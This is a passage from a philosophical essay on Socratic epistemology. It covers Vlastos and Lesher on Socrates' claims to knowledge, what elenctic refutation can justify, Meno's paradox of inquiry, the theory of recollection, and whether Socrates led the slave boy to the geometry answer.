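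Vlastos's own solution was that Socrates uses "know" in two senses. *Certain* knowledge is infallible, and Socrates has none. *Elenctic* knowledge is a belief that has stood up to questioning but could still be wrong. The passage in the *Gorgias* fits this well, because Socrates says that he does not know and supports his view by reporting past conversations in which nobody managed to defend the opposite one.

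Lesher objects that Socrates is unlikely to give "know" two senses without warning, since he assumes elsewhere that a word such as "piety" names one quality in all its uses, and he makes fun of the sophist Prodicus for splitting meanings. Lesher also argues that Socrates does not need a second sense. A car owner who knows that mechanics make mistakes says that she *thinks* the car has been repaired, rather than inventing a weaker sense of "repaired". Socrates could likewise say that he thinks he knows, and in the *Charmides* he already distinguishes knowing something from thinking that one knows it. Nor does Socrates sound tentative when he claims knowledge. In the *Apology* he says that he will never fear death, which may be a blessing, more than things he knows to be evils. Finally, in the *Meno* he says that knowledge differs from true belief by being stable, and elenctic knowledge would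 not be stable.

The last objection seems the strongest. Socrates is explaining to a jury why he would rather die than stop philosophizing, and a belief that might be refuted in the next conversation is a poor thing to die for. Vlastos could answer that people do stake their lives on beliefs they know to be fallible. But then the strength of the conviction is what matters, and calling it "knowledge" adds little.

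Lesher proposes instead that Socrates knows that particular kinds of action are wrong, such as disobeying the god who told him to philosophize, but does not know general truths about virtue, such as what it is, whether it guarantees happiness, or whether doing wrong is worse than suffering it. At 509a he is discussing one of these general questions. The distinction is not sharp, because "doing wrong is bad", which Socrates says he knows, is itself fairly general. Still, someone can know that two things are bad without knowing which is worse.

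Lesher's proposal requires that a person can know an act is wrong without being able to define wrongness. Benson and Wolfsdorf think Socrates denies this, and holds that someone who does not know what virtue is cannot know anything about virtue, including which acts are virtuous. In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach called this a fallacy, since it would leave nobody with any known examples from which to work out a definition. The best evidence for Benson and Wolfsdorf's reading is the end of the *Hippias Major*, where Socrates imagines someone asking how he can know which speeches are fine when he does not know what fineness is. Lesher replies that this may be a real question about *how* he knows, and that someone who cannot answer it may still know. That reading is possible, but the imaginary questioner goes on to suggest that someone in this condition is better off dead, which is a harsh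 judgment if he lacks only an explanation.

Whichever solution is right, the elenchus has not given Socrates knowledge of the claim he defended against Polus, except in Vlastos's weaker sense. On Lesher's account, the elenchus does not seem to be the source of Socrates' other moral knowledge either. Socrates' questions begin from judgements that, Lesher says, neither he nor the people he questions doubt, for example that it is good to honour one's parents and to tell the truth.

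### What the conversations could support

Even if questioning doesn't yield moral knowledge, it might give someone good reason to believe a moral claim. Strong (1994), in *Knowledge and Method in Socratic Thought*, argues that it can in principle, if something inside or outside the argument supports the premises. He adds that Socrates often announces success when this condition is not met, and habitually overestimates what his arguments have achieved. The refutation of Polus supports this criticism. Socrates offers some support for his second premise, but not enough to justify saying that his conclusion has been "proved".

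On Benson's non-constructive reading, Socrates' refutations support no moral conclusions. He defended this reading in a 1995 paper by working through the refutations in the *Euthyphro*, *Charmides* and *Laches*. He set the *Gorgias* apart because it reads more like a defence of Socrates' own thesis than a test of what Polus and Callicles know. Even there, he argued, Socrates shows only that their claims conflict with other things they believe. Benson traced Socrates' convictions to other kinds of argument, such as the speech in the *Crito* in which Socrates imagines the laws of Athens addressing him. He also allowed that repeated examinations of many people might show a view to be untenable. This is a large concession, since it lets refutations yield something positive when there are enough of them.

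It is also doubtful that Socrates saw his refutations as Benson does. Leaving the *Gorgias* aside, Santana found refutations in the *Crito*, the *Euthyphro* and the first book of the *Republic* after which Socrates says that the thesis is false and expects the other person to abandon it. Santana does not claim that these passages show Socrates was entitled to say so. Gentzler points out that Benson's reading also fails to explain why Socrates continues after Euthyphro and Hippias have run out of answers. He has already exposed their ignorance, yet he proposes answers of his own and examines those too.

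The *Hippias Major* shows what this further inquiry can achieve. Socrates first suggests that the fine is the seemly, but seemly things only *appear* fine, and something can be fine without appearing so. He then suggests the useful, which covers eyes, horses, ships and laws, but people can also use things for bad ends. So he narrows the proposal to what is useful for producing good. But if the fine produces the good, as a father produces a son, they must be two different things, and Socrates wants to say that the fine is itself good. Each proposal repairs a fault in the one before, and although none survives, Socrates and Hippias end up knowing more about what a successful definition would have to do.

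Wolfsdorf built a general account on this pattern in 2003. He regards the search for definitions as largely cooperative. Socrates introduces conditions that any correct definition must meet, such as that temperance is always fine, and the two speakers reject proposals that do not meet them. Wolfsdorf argues that later proposals in a dialogue meet conditions that earlier ones failed, so the search makes progress even though it ends in aporia. This seems right about the *Hippias Major*, and it explains why Socrates keeps going. It fits the *Gorgias* badly, since Polus and Callicles are opponents and Socrates already has an answer to defend. The account also makes the result depend on the conditions, which usually come from Socrates. He may take a condition to be self-evident or widely accepted, or he may draw it from experience or his other beliefs. If the search relies on a false condition,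 it will move steadily away from the truth while the speakers think they are making progress.

In a 1998 account that applies to opponents and partners alike, Don Adams holds that Socrates believes whatever the evidence favours, and that most of the evidence for a refutation's conclusion is *inside* the argument. Charmides, for example, gives up his definition of temperance because Socrates has shown him a series of examples. This account explains why Socrates can sound both certain and open-minded. In the *Crito* he says that he follows only the argument that seems best to him on reflection (46b). After concluding that he must not escape, he tells Crito that objecting will be useless, then invites him to speak if he thinks he can achieve anything (54d). In the "iron and adamant" passage, Socrates likewise challenges Callicles to undo his reasons while saying how strong they are.

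Adams's account is the most useful of these for judging a single refutation, because it focuses on how good the examples are. The argument with Polus is fairly weak by that standard. Socrates surveys many kinds of fine thing but no individual actions, and he never explains away Polus's own evidence, the career of Archelaus. A fair-minded listener might end up less sure that Archelaus was happy, but not convinced that he was wretched. The limitation is that Socrates chooses the examples, so if he and Polus both overlook a counterexample, the evidence will seem better than it is.

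Many conversations with different people might correct for this, and Brickhouse and Smith argued in 1991 that Socrates relied on them. In their view, he examines how people live as well as what they say. When someone's beliefs conflict, questioning reveals which he holds more deeply, and he gives up the others. Polus, for example, turns out to be more attached to believing that doing wrong is shameful than to believing that doing wrong is better than suffering it. Socrates found that people who at first disagreed with him ended up sharing his basic moral beliefs after he questioned them, and he concluded that everyone holds these beliefs deep down. On this view, he can tell Crito that few people accept his principles because few profess them, and still tell Polus that the whole world agrees with him because everyone's other beliefs lead to those principles.

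If someone's deepest beliefs are wrong, though, making his beliefs more consistent can make him a worse man. A man brought up in a family feud may be certain that an injured man must take revenge, and may have come more recently, and less firmly, to believe that one should never wrong an innocent person. Socrates' questions would show him that his kind of revenge sometimes falls on the innocent. If he resolves the conflict by giving up the belief he holds less deeply, he will continue the feud and no longer think it wrong to harm innocent people.

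Brickhouse and Smith saw this danger and said that examination could make such a person more immoral. They answer that Socrates thinks people's deepest moral beliefs are right, and that his evidence is the long series of opponents who came round to his views. But their own objection to Vlastos applies here too, since past refutations cannot show which beliefs are true, only that people came to agree with Socrates. They might have agreed because most of them were free Greek men with a similar upbringing, and such men could share a deep belief that was false. In the *Meno*, Meno takes it for granted that a slave should not govern his master, and Socrates uses the point against him without questioning slavery. The agreement is also less complete than Socrates suggests, since Callicles, for one, remains unconvinced.

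Irwin lists what Socrates must assume if questioning is to support his positive views. The people he questions must start with fairly reasonable beliefs and answer honestly, and when they change their minds they must move to something more reasonable. Irwin adds that it is hard to decide whether these assumptions are plausible. They are probably true of some people on some subjects, but the first one fails for the man with the feud. More questioning might help him, but only if it brought in better beliefs than the ones he started with, for instance about what he would want for his own children. Gentzler notes that Socrates wants beliefs to be comprehensive as well as consistent, covering many kinds of case and the principles that explain them. That rules out more bad theories than consistency alone. Two people who disagree seriously might still each arrive at such a set of beliefs, and the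 early dialogues do not explain why either set should be true.

Brickhouse and Smith also point out that Socrates relied on more than conversation. The oracle had singled him out, and his "divine sign", a warning that he said came when he was about to do something wrong, often held him back. He could take both as evidence that he was living rightly, which would have made his confidence more reasonable by his own standards. But this evidence did not come from questioning, and he could not pass it on to Polus.

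## How can anyone recognize an answer they did not already know?

When Meno runs out of definitions, Socrates suggests that they go on looking for one together, although he says he has no idea what virtue is either. In Plato's *Meno* the young man replies with three questions in quick succession (80d):

1. How will Socrates look for something when he does not know at all what it is?
2. Which of the things he does not know will he take as the object of his search?
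3. If he does hit upon it, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?"

Suppose a new warehouse worker has to fetch a grommet but has never heard the word. She does not know what to look for, so she has no reason to try one shelf before another. Even if she happened to pick up a grommet, she would not know that she could stop. A search needs a starting point and a target, but also a way to tell when it is over. Meno's last question raises this problem of recognition.

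### Socrates' dilemma

Socrates says he sees what Meno means, and restates it as an argument that nobody can inquire into anything (80e). People cannot inquire into what they know, because they know it already and have no need to. Nor can they inquire into what they do not know, because they do not know what to inquire into. Fine (2014), in *The Possibility of Inquiry*, adds a premise that Socrates leaves unstated, and the argument then looks like this:

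1. For any given thing, a person either knows it or does not know it.
2. If she knows it, she cannot inquire into it.
3. If she does not know it, she cannot inquire into it.
4. So she cannot inquire into anything.

The argument is valid if "know" means the same thing in every line. Premise 1 is then an instance of the law of excluded middle, which says that either a statement or its denial is true. Both alternatives lead to the same conclusion. The difficulty is finding one meaning of "know" that makes premises 2 and 3 both true.

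Suppose that knowing a thing means knowing everything about it. Premise 2 is then true, since someone who knows everything about water has nothing left to ask. But premise 3 is false, because scientists who did not know everything about water inquired into it and discovered that it was H2O. Suppose instead that knowing a thing means having at least some idea of it. Premise 3 is then true, for the same reason that the warehouse worker cannot start. But premise 2 is false, because the scientists had some idea of water and that helped them inquire.

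Premises 2 and 3 are both true if "know" means complete knowledge in premise 2 and "not know" means complete ignorance in premise 3. But they then leave out partial knowledge, so the conclusion does not follow. It would follow only if premise 1 were that everyone is either completely knowledgeable or completely ignorant about each thing, which is plainly false. Fine concludes that no reading makes the argument valid and all its premises true.

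Premise 2 is also weak because Socrates supports it by saying that people who know have no *need* to inquire, which does not show that they cannot. As Fine notes, with that support alone, the conclusion would be that inquiry is either impossible or pointless.

Meno asked only about Socrates and virtue, while Socrates' version makes the argument general and adds the case of people who already know. Socrates also drops the words "at all", though this probably matters little. Julius Moravcsik thought the omission was important, because a person can search for something she does not know in one way if she knows it in another. Ohkusa, in *The Possibility of Socratic Enquiry*, objects that Socrates would then have to qualify his own claim of ignorance, and he never does. In Lee Perlman's translation of Plato, Socrates accuses himself of knowing "absolutely nothing at all" about virtue (71b), and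 after explaining recollection he still says that he and Meno know neither what virtue is nor what it is like (87b). Fine adds that both speakers use the phrase in some places and omit it in others, apparently for emphasis.

Socrates also leaves out the problem of recognition, and this omission seems more serious. His dilemma is about whether a person can inquire, not whether she can tell that an answer she has found is right. Fine thinks the omission does no harm, because all three of Meno's questions come from the same worry, that Socrates is in a "cognitive blank" about virtue. In her view, if he has some true beliefs about virtue, he can both start looking for it and realize when he has found it. That may well have been Meno's worry. But a person can have many ideas about what she is looking for and still be unable to tell whether she has found it, so a good reply to the dilemma might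 leave the problem of recognition unsolved.

### Checking an answer

Suppose you ask someone for a number, other than 1 and 8,051, that divides 8,051 exactly. She tries for a while and gives up. If a friend then suggests 83, she can do the division, get 97 with no remainder, and be sure the friend is right. She could recognize the answer without having known it, because she knew what a factor is and how to test for one. Finding a factor of a number hundreds of digits long may take years, but a computer can check one almost instantly.

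Now suppose a friend suggests to her that virtue is the knowledge of good and bad. She has no agreed calculation for checking this. She could test it against people she considers virtuous, or against general beliefs about virtue, such as that it is always a fine thing. Socrates uses both kinds of test, and they can show that a definition conflicts with what someone believes, as when Meno's definition of virtue as the "power of governing" turned out to cover unjust rulers. But passing these tests only shows that a definition fits the beliefs she tested it against, and someone with different beliefs might accept a different answer.

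What Meno wants Socrates to recognize is also ambiguous. Fine distinguishes knowing that virtue is such-and-such from knowing that this is the thing one was looking for. In the arithmetic example, the woman gains both kinds of knowledge at once, because when she does the division and learns that 83 is a factor, she also knows that it answers the question. With virtue, someone could see that a proposed definition answers the question "What is virtue?" without knowing whether it is true. Telling whether it is true is the harder part of the problem, and what Socrates says about definitions makes it harder still.

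### The priority of definition

Socrates declines to say whether virtue is teachable because, he says, he cannot know what a thing is like without knowing what it is. He asks whether someone who had no idea who Meno was could know if he was handsome, rich or well born, and Meno agrees that this is impossible (71b). The example is less convincing than it seems, because a harbour official may know that the owner of a certain ship is rich without having any idea who the owner is. Having no idea who Meno is also seems a much deeper kind of ignorance than being unable to define virtue.

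Scholars call Socrates' principle the priority of definition. Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, separates its claim about particular examples of virtue from its claim about general truths about virtue. 71b supports the second claim. Together, the two claims imply that Socrates knows neither examples of virtue nor general truths about it, so he cannot test a definition against either, at least if the test has to use things he knows.

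Geach, who called Socrates' position the "Socratic fallacy", thought Socrates also held that examples are no use in finding a definition. According to Geach, people can make progress if they agree about examples and look for a criterion that fits them, or if they agree about a criterion and apply it to examples. If they agree about neither, they cannot tell whether they mean the same thing by the word, and they will learn anything only by accident. He also thought it obvious that we know "heaps of things" without definitions. For instance, a child can know that it was unfair of her brother to eat both cakes long before she can say what fairness is.

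A common reply is that Socrates does use examples. In the *Laches* he accepts that soldiers who stand their ground are courageous, and asks what they have in common with other courageous people. Brickhouse and Smith conclude that he requires a definition only for expert judgement, the ability to tell in general which things are virtuous and which are not. Wolfsdorf thinks that the *Hippias Major* rules this out. Socrates says there that he was criticising some parts of speeches and praising others as fine when someone asked how he could tell, since he could not say what the fine is (286c–d), and that he went away angry with himself. Wolfsdorf argues that Socrates would have had no reason to be angry if he had thought that he knew the answer in ordinary cases like these. Even Lesher, who denies that Socrates needs a definition to know particular cases, accepts that in the *Meno* he needs one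 to know what virtue is like.

Benson accepts that Socrates held the principle in full but denies that it is a fallacy. He agrees with Geach that people know many things about virtue in the ordinary sense of "know". But in his view Socrates, who counts any inconsistency as proof of ignorance, is interested in a much more demanding sense, in which knowing anything about virtue requires knowing what virtue is. William Prior reaches a similar verdict in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* (1998), calling the supposed fallacy an innocent consequence of Plato's theory of knowledge.

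This seems to be the best defence of the principle. It is quite plausible that nobody can fully understand why virtue is teachable without understanding what virtue is, and Socrates can still use examples that he merely believes are correct. But the defence makes the problem of recognition worse. Suppose that Socrates finds a definition that fits every example and general truth about virtue that he believes, which are all he has to test it with. By his own standard, he did not know any of these things before he knew the definition, so it is hard to see how they could give him knowledge of it.

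As a possible solution, Fine points out that the principle does not require people to learn things in any particular order, so a person could come to know what virtue is and what it is like at the same time. This is a bit like filling in a crossword, where a solver may be unsure of every answer until the last few go in, and then be sure of them all because they fit together. But the solver also has clues, and without them she could fill the whole grid with words that fit together but are wrong.

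Vlasits, in *Review of Gail Fine, The Possibility of Inquiry*, doubts that Socrates separated knowing from inquiring as carefully as Fine does. As soon as Socrates has stated his principle, he puts aside the question of whether virtue is teachable and asks what it is, as though nobody could properly *investigate* anything else about virtue first. Vlasits argues that if this is Socrates' rule, Meno's questions are a sharp challenge to an unreasonably strict method, not a sign of confusion. Socrates later says that if he had control over Meno they would settle what virtue is first, but he agrees to consider whether it is teachable by starting from a hypothesis (86d–87b). So perhaps the rule was always more of a strong preference. But Vlasits is right that Meno's questions have force against someone who makes definitions so important.

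### What Socrates says about recollection

Socrates does not answer the three questions one by one. He says he has heard something true and admirable from priests and priestesses who try to explain their practices, and from Pindar and other poets (81a–b). They say the human soul is immortal. It reaches an end, which people call dying, but is later born again, and so people should live as piously as they can.

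Socrates concludes from this that the soul has learned everything, since it has been born many times and has seen everything both here and in the underworld (81c–d). It is therefore not surprising that it can recollect what it once knew about virtue and other things. Because all nature is akin, someone who has recollected one thing can discover all the rest if he is brave and does not give up. Searching and learning, then, are entirely recollection. Socrates adds that Meno's argument would make people lazy, while this account makes them keen to search.

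Meno asks him to teach him that this is so. Socrates calls him a rogue for trying to catch him in a contradiction, since he has just said that there is no teaching, and he questions the slave about the square instead. Afterwards he uses the slave's answers to argue for the theory (85b–86b):

1. The opinions the slave gave were all his own, though he did not know the answer.
2. So a person can have true opinions about things he does not know.
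3. These opinions are like a dream at present. If someone asks the slave the same things often and in different ways, he will know them as exactly as anyone.
4. He will then have recovered the knowledge from within himself, and this is recollection.
5. He must either have acquired the knowledge at some time or always have had it.
6. Nobody taught him geometry in this life, so he had it when he was not a human being.
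7. At every time he either has or has not been a human being, so his soul has been in this condition for all time.
8. If the truth about things is always in the soul, the soul must be immortal.

The last steps are weak. The slave might have learned geometry before he was born without having always known it. Even if his soul has always existed, it could still perish tomorrow. Socrates also first uses the soul's immortality to explain recollection, then uses recollection to show that the soul is immortal. The slave's performance is supposed to be new evidence, so the argument is not quite circular, but it depends heavily on that performance.

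Another difficulty with step 1 is that the slave's opinions included two wrong answers, which were as much his own as the right one. He was sure enough of the first to introduce it with "clearly" (82e). So we can't conclude that someone has recollected an opinion because it comes from within him or because he is confident in it.

When Socrates finishes, Meno says he likes the argument, though he does not know why. Socrates says he likes it too, but would not confidently insist on most of what he has said (86b). He does not specify which parts he means, though the soul's earlier lives are an obvious candidate. The one point he would fight for in word and deed is that people will be better, braver and less helpless if they think they ought to search for what they do not know than if they think they cannot find it and have no duty to look (86b–c).

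This is a claim about the effects of believing in inquiry, and it may be true whether or not the soul has lived before. It gives Meno a good reason to keep searching but no way to recognize the answer, since a brave and energetic person can also settle on the wrong one.

### Does recollection answer Meno's questions?

Memory is a clever model for what puzzles Meno. Someone who has forgotten an old neighbour's name can still try to remember it. She knows whose name she wants, can reject "Harris" and "Harrison", and recognizes "Hammond" as soon as a friend says it. She does not know the name, since she cannot say it, but she can start looking, has a target and can tell when she has found it. If finding out about virtue were like this, all three questions would have an answer. A name can also feel right and be wrong. She can check it in an old address book, but Socrates mentions no similar check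 for virtue.

Fine thinks Plato can show that inquiry is possible by distinguishing knowledge from true belief, without appealing to recollection. In the *Meno*, knowledge is true belief that someone has tied down by working out the reason for it. Socrates lacks this knowledge of virtue, but he has beliefs about it, and true beliefs are enough to start and guide a search. So premise 3 of the dilemma is false. On Fine's reading, Plato also uses the theory of recollection to explain how inquiry can succeed, though she admits that he leaves the details vague.

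Fine's solution convincingly answers Meno's questions about how to search and what to aim at, and it could be right even if she has misdiagnosed Meno's mistake. One might object to her diagnosis that Meno cannot have overlooked something so simple. Later in the dialogue he wonders why people value knowledge more than correct opinion (97c–d), so he seems to have been aware that there is something between knowledge and complete ignorance.

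The answer is less convincing for the problem of recognition. True beliefs will help someone recognize the right definition if she relies on them rather than on her false ones, but she cannot tell which are true just by having them. Charmides believed that temperance is quietness and that temperance is always a fine thing, but he could not tell which belief to keep just from holding both.

Fine also holds that the soul had knowledge before birth but lost it, so no knowledge is innate. This is hard to reconcile with Socrates' statement that the slave will take up the knowledge "himself from himself" (85d). Fine takes him to mean that the slave will work things out for himself, which Vlasits finds forced. Socrates' later remark about the truth always being in the soul (86b) also seems to fit innate knowledge better.

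The dispute affects how far recollection can explain recognition. If the knowledge is still in the soul, a person who hears the right definition might be matching it with something she already has, as with the neighbour's name. If she has lost the knowledge completely, she has nothing to match the definition with. Her earlier learning might still have left her with a tendency, perhaps even a reliable one, to prefer true answers to false ones, but she would have to trust it without being able to see why the answer was true.

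Dominic Scott treats the problem of recognition as central. According to Fine, he agrees with her about what Meno himself means, but he finds a deeper difficulty in the question, the problem of discovery, and thinks Plato designed the theory of recollection to deal with it. This difficulty remains even for people who start with beliefs. If they find a definition that agrees with those beliefs, how can they come to *know* that it is correct, when they did not know the beliefs were true?

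On Scott's reading, then, recollection is meant to explain how people recognize the right answer. They don't need a theory of the soul to start looking or to have a target, because rough beliefs are enough for that. This reading makes the theory more important than Fine's does, and it fits the difficulty that the priority of definition creates. But the theory may not succeed. If knowledge hidden in the soul confirms the right definition, people need some way to tell when this has happened, and the slave's confidence in his wrong answer shows that feeling sure is not enough.

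In a 1965 paper, Vlastos proposed a much less mysterious account, in which Plato uses "recollection" in the *Meno* to mean any advance in knowledge that comes from seeing logical relationships. This fits the remark that all nature is akin, if the remark means that truths are connected and that someone who has grasped one can work his way to others. It also makes sense of asking the slave the same things in different ways, since he would see more of the connections.

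On the inference reading, all three questions have an answer when people have secure starting points. They can search by working out what follows from what they already accept, they can aim at whatever would settle the question, and they recognize the answer when they see that it follows. The woman who divided 8,051 by 83 recognized a factor in much this way. But when the question is about virtue, the starting points are themselves in dispute. Someone who reasons perfectly from a false belief about justice may arrive at another false belief and feel that she has discovered something. So this reading explains how someone can see that a conclusion follows, but it does not solve the problem of the elenchus.

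Recollection might help with that problem if it meant more than inference. Potter pointed out that Vlastos's solution requires ineradicable true beliefs, and knowledge left over from before birth could be their source. Ohkusa defends a view of this kind, on which recollection is an assumption that supports Socrates' usual method rather than replacing it. Socrates tells Meno to watch the slave recollecting while the slave is still giving wrong answers (82e), which suggests that refutation is part of the process. Ohkusa also notices a parallel in the *Gorgias*, where Socrates tells Callicles that he will be persuaded if they examine the same things often and better (513c–d). This is close to what Socrates says the slave will need to have knowledge.

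The parallel is a good reason to think Plato saw the two methods as connected. But it is weak evidence that repeated questioning leads to moral truth, because Callicles is never persuaded and the slave's future knowledge is only a prediction. If Socratic questioning does work, recollection would explain why, but Socrates says he will not insist on most of the theory.

### How did the soul learn in the first place?

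According to an old objection, the theory only moves the puzzle to an earlier time. If people can discover things now because their souls learned them earlier, how did their souls learn them then? If they learned by inquiry, Meno could ask how they searched and how they recognized what they found. If they relied on still earlier learning, the same question arises about that learning, and so on without end. If they needed no earlier learning, learning is possible without recollection, perhaps in this life too.

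The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz admired the conversation with the slave, but he pressed this objection in his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, written in the early 1700s. He argued that however far back we go, the soul must have had some knowledge that it did not get from an earlier state. If we avoid this by supposing that the soul is eternal, then its knowledge never had a beginning, which means that it is innate. Leibniz therefore kept the idea of innate knowledge and rejected the idea of earlier lives.

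Plato's text offers two possible replies. One is that the soul learned by seeing rather than by inquiry. Socrates says that it has *seen* everything (81c), and people do not have to search for what is in front of them. Someone who is introduced to Meno at dinner learns what he looks like without looking for him, and can recognize him the next day. This stops the regress, because Meno's questions are about searching. But virtue has no outward appearance like Meno's, so a soul could watch any number of brave and just acts, in this world or the underworld, without seeing what makes them virtuous. In the *Meno*, Socrates does not explain what it would be to see that. If the soul saw virtue and did not realize what it was looking at, this reply only moves the problem of recognition to an earlier life.

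The other reply is that there was no first act of learning, since Socrates concludes in the later passage that the slave's soul has possessed these truths for all time (86a). This also stops the regress, but it relies on one of the weak steps in his argument and fits poorly with the earlier passage, where the soul seems to have learned things by being born many times and seeing them. It also doesn't explain why the soul should have been right about virtue all along.

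Fine's reading avoids the regress more simply. On her view, people can inquire without earlier knowledge because true beliefs are enough, and the same could have been true of souls before birth. But if souls once acquired knowledge without any earlier knowledge, it is not clear why prenatal knowledge is needed to explain how living people succeed. The inference reading also avoids the regress, because a person can see that one statement follows from another without having seen it before. The soul's earlier lives then have no role in the explanation, though they were the only part of Socrates' reply that could have explained where a person's true beliefs about virtue come from.

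## Did the boy in the Meno find the answer or was he led to it?

Socrates' argument for recollection rests on his geometry lesson with Meno's slave. If Socrates in effect told the slave the answer, the lesson shows only that the slave would agree with his master's guest. Translators usually call him "the boy", but Greeks used the same word for slaves of any age, and Plato does not say how old he is. The boy grew up in Meno's house, so Meno can vouch that he has had no lessons in geometry (85e). Before starting, Socrates asks Meno to watch whether the boy is recollecting or learning from him.

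### The lesson

Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long and asks the boy for its area. The boy multiplies two by two and gets four square feet, then says that a square twice as large would be eight. Socrates then asks how long the sides of the larger square would be (82d–e).

The boy answers that the side is clearly double, which would make it four feet. Socrates draws the square on a four-foot line and points out that it contains four squares as large as the first, so its area is sixteen square feet. When he asks whether four times as large is double, the boy says "No, by Zeus".

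Eight is twice four and half of sixteen, so Socrates suggests that the side must be longer than two feet and shorter than four. The boy agrees and tries three. He works out that three times three is nine, not eight, so three is wrong too. Socrates asks him to try again, and says he can show them the line if he does not want to count. The boy swears that he does not know (84a).

Socrates had a good reason to let him point. The side is the square root of 8, about 2.83 feet, and no fraction equals it exactly, so the boy could never have found the length by trying fractions between two and three.

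Socrates then tells Meno that the boy is better off for having felt the torpedo fish's shock, because he will now be glad to look for the answer. Earlier he would have told any number of people that a square with double the area needs sides of double the length. Socrates also tells Meno to catch him if he teaches or explains anything instead of asking for the boy's opinions (84d).

The last part of the lesson (84d–85b) goes like this:

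1. Socrates draws the two-foot square again and adds three more like it, which makes a square of sixteen feet.
2. He draws a diagonal across each small square, so that the four diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle.
3. He asks how large the tilted square is, and the boy does not understand.
4. He asks whether each diagonal cuts a small square in half, and the boy agrees that it does.
5. The boy counts four halves inside the tilted square and two in one small square, and says that four is double two.
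6. The boy says that the tilted square is eight feet.
7. Socrates asks which line it comes from, and the boy points to the diagonal.

Each half has an area of 2, so four of them make 8. Socrates then says that the experts call this line the diagonal, and the boy agrees that the double square is the square on the diagonal.

### Who supplied the answer?

The boy comes up with both wrong answers himself and does most of the arithmetic that refutes them. But Socrates draws the diagonal, without warning, immediately after promising Meno that he will only ask questions. In this last part, the boy never proposes anything that Socrates has not already drawn. He replies 18 times in Lee Perlman's translation. Eleven of the replies simply agree with Socrates, and one is "I do not understand". Five give a number or a comparison, such as "four" or "double", and in the remaining one the boy points to the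 line.

The jump to the diagonal has puzzled scholars too. Socrates first asks *how long* the side is, but the boy never says and ends by showing which line it is. M. S. Brown argued in 1967 that the lesson therefore has two parts with different questions, a failed calculation followed by geometry that Plato thought less rigorous. Thomas (1970), in *A Re-examination of the Slave-boy Interview*, replies that Socrates wants to know throughout how to construct the double square and keeps asking which line it comes from. Thomas seems to be right about this, but he agrees that the change is abrupt and writes the conversation he thinks Plato could have added.

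In Thomas's version, Socrates places the two-foot square beside a measured line. He cuts a stick to the length of the square's diagonal and swings it down onto the measured line, where it ends between the two-foot and three-foot marks. The boy can already work out that the side he wants is longer than two feet, which gives an area of four square feet, and shorter than three, which gives nine. So he has some reason to suspect that the diagonal is the side he wants. It is only a suspicion because, as Thomas acknowledges, two lines can both be between two and three feet long without being equal. But the boy would have had a reason to consider the diagonal before Socrates showed him that it was the right length.

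Even in this version, Socrates draws the diagonal himself. He could have given a weaker hint. The boy has agreed that the square he wants is half of the sixteen-foot square, which consists of four small squares. Socrates might have asked him to find different ways of cutting a small square in half, and waited to see whether he thought of cutting it from corner to corner.

### The objection that the questions are leading

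The psychologist B. F. Skinner called the scene with the boy "one of the great frauds in the history of education". Dillon (1980), in *Curiosity as Non Sequitur of Socratic Questioning*, quotes him alongside Jerome Eckstein, who thought Plato meant it as a farce, not a model of teaching. Marshall (2019), in *Socrates' defensible devices in Plato's Meno*, describes a broader complaint by many educators that Socrates hands people ready-made arguments bit by bit, and that they assent and lose the chance to think for themselves.

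Marshall defends Socrates mostly for the way he treats Meno. In Marshall's view, Meno is not yet willing to construct arguments, so Socrates gives him some, and Meno will have to think harder when he tries them on Anytus. This defence does not help much with the boy, who has nobody to try his answer about the diagonal on. The boy also has more reason than Meno to be agreeable, because he is a slave, his master is watching, and he cannot walk away as Euthyphro did.

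Defenders of the lesson usually accept that the questions are leading. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the *Meno* says so, and adds that Socrates eventually shows the boy the answer in the form of a question (84e). But the article considers it more important that Socrates helps him work through the reasoning, so that he sees how the answer follows from things he already believed. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare similarly reply that Socrates gave the boy options, but the boy judged for himself which were correct and did not rely on Socrates as an authority.

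The first half of the lesson supports this reply fairly well. The boy is confident that the side is four feet, but gives this up because he can see four squares where there should be two. He gives up his next answer, three feet, because he can multiply three by three. Socrates does not have to tell him that he is wrong. In *Anamnesis in the Meno*, Vlastos (1965) even says that correcting the two mistakes amounts, for practical purposes, to a proof, because it shows that both answers are inconsistent with the rule that a square with a side of *x* feet has an area of *x*² square feet. Socrates never states this rule, but Vlastos thinks that with more time Socrates could have brought the boy to understand a proper proof of it.

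Dimas reports in *True Belief in the Meno* that Benson denies the boy even recognizes his false answers as false, because Benson thinks only someone with knowledge could do that and the boy has none. Dimas disagrees, and holds that the boy can have sufficient reason for a belief without yet having knowledge. Dimas seems to be right, at least on any ordinary understanding of "recognize". A shopkeeper who adds up a bill twice and gets different totals can see that one of them is wrong, even if she has no theory of addition. Benson may be right in some more demanding sense of the word, but then the boy's failure to recognize his mistakes doesn't suggest that he was merely doing as he was told.

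In *Socrates, Wisdom and Pedagogy*, Rudebusch (2011) replies differently, arguing that some of Socrates' hints are misleading. Socrates says that the side of this square is two feet and asks what the side of the double square will be. This draws attention to the side, when the boy needs the diagonal, and makes "double" the natural answer. Later Socrates gets him to agree that the line is longer than two feet and shorter than four, which makes three the obvious guess. Rudebusch thinks that Socrates gives these false leads on purpose to test whether people know what they think they know. He finds the same pattern in Socrates' conversations with Laches, Euthyphro and Meno himself. On this reading, Socrates does not steer the boy steadily towards the answer, at least until the boy admits that he does not know.

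The false leads support Socrates less than one might expect, because the boy follows both. That suggests he tends to follow the questions, and the diagonal is simply the third answer they lead him to. But he abandons the first two answers when the areas turn out to be wrong, which counts in his favour. If he would also have abandoned the diagonal had it given an area of nine or ten instead of eight, then he did not accept it just because Socrates drew it.

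The second half of the lesson never tests whether the boy is following. In the first half, he can go wrong by saying yes, and he does. When Socrates draws the square on the four-foot line and asks whether this is the eight-foot square, the boy says "Certainly". After the diagonal appears, Socrates asks no question to which "yes" would be a wrong answer, so a boy who had stopped following and was agreeing out of politeness would have given the same eleven replies.

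He would probably not have given the other seven. When Socrates asks how large the tilted square is, the boy says he does not understand, whereas someone who only wanted to please might have guessed. He then counts the halves correctly and reaches a total of eight, which he could easily have got wrong. This is slight evidence, but it suggests that he was following the count.

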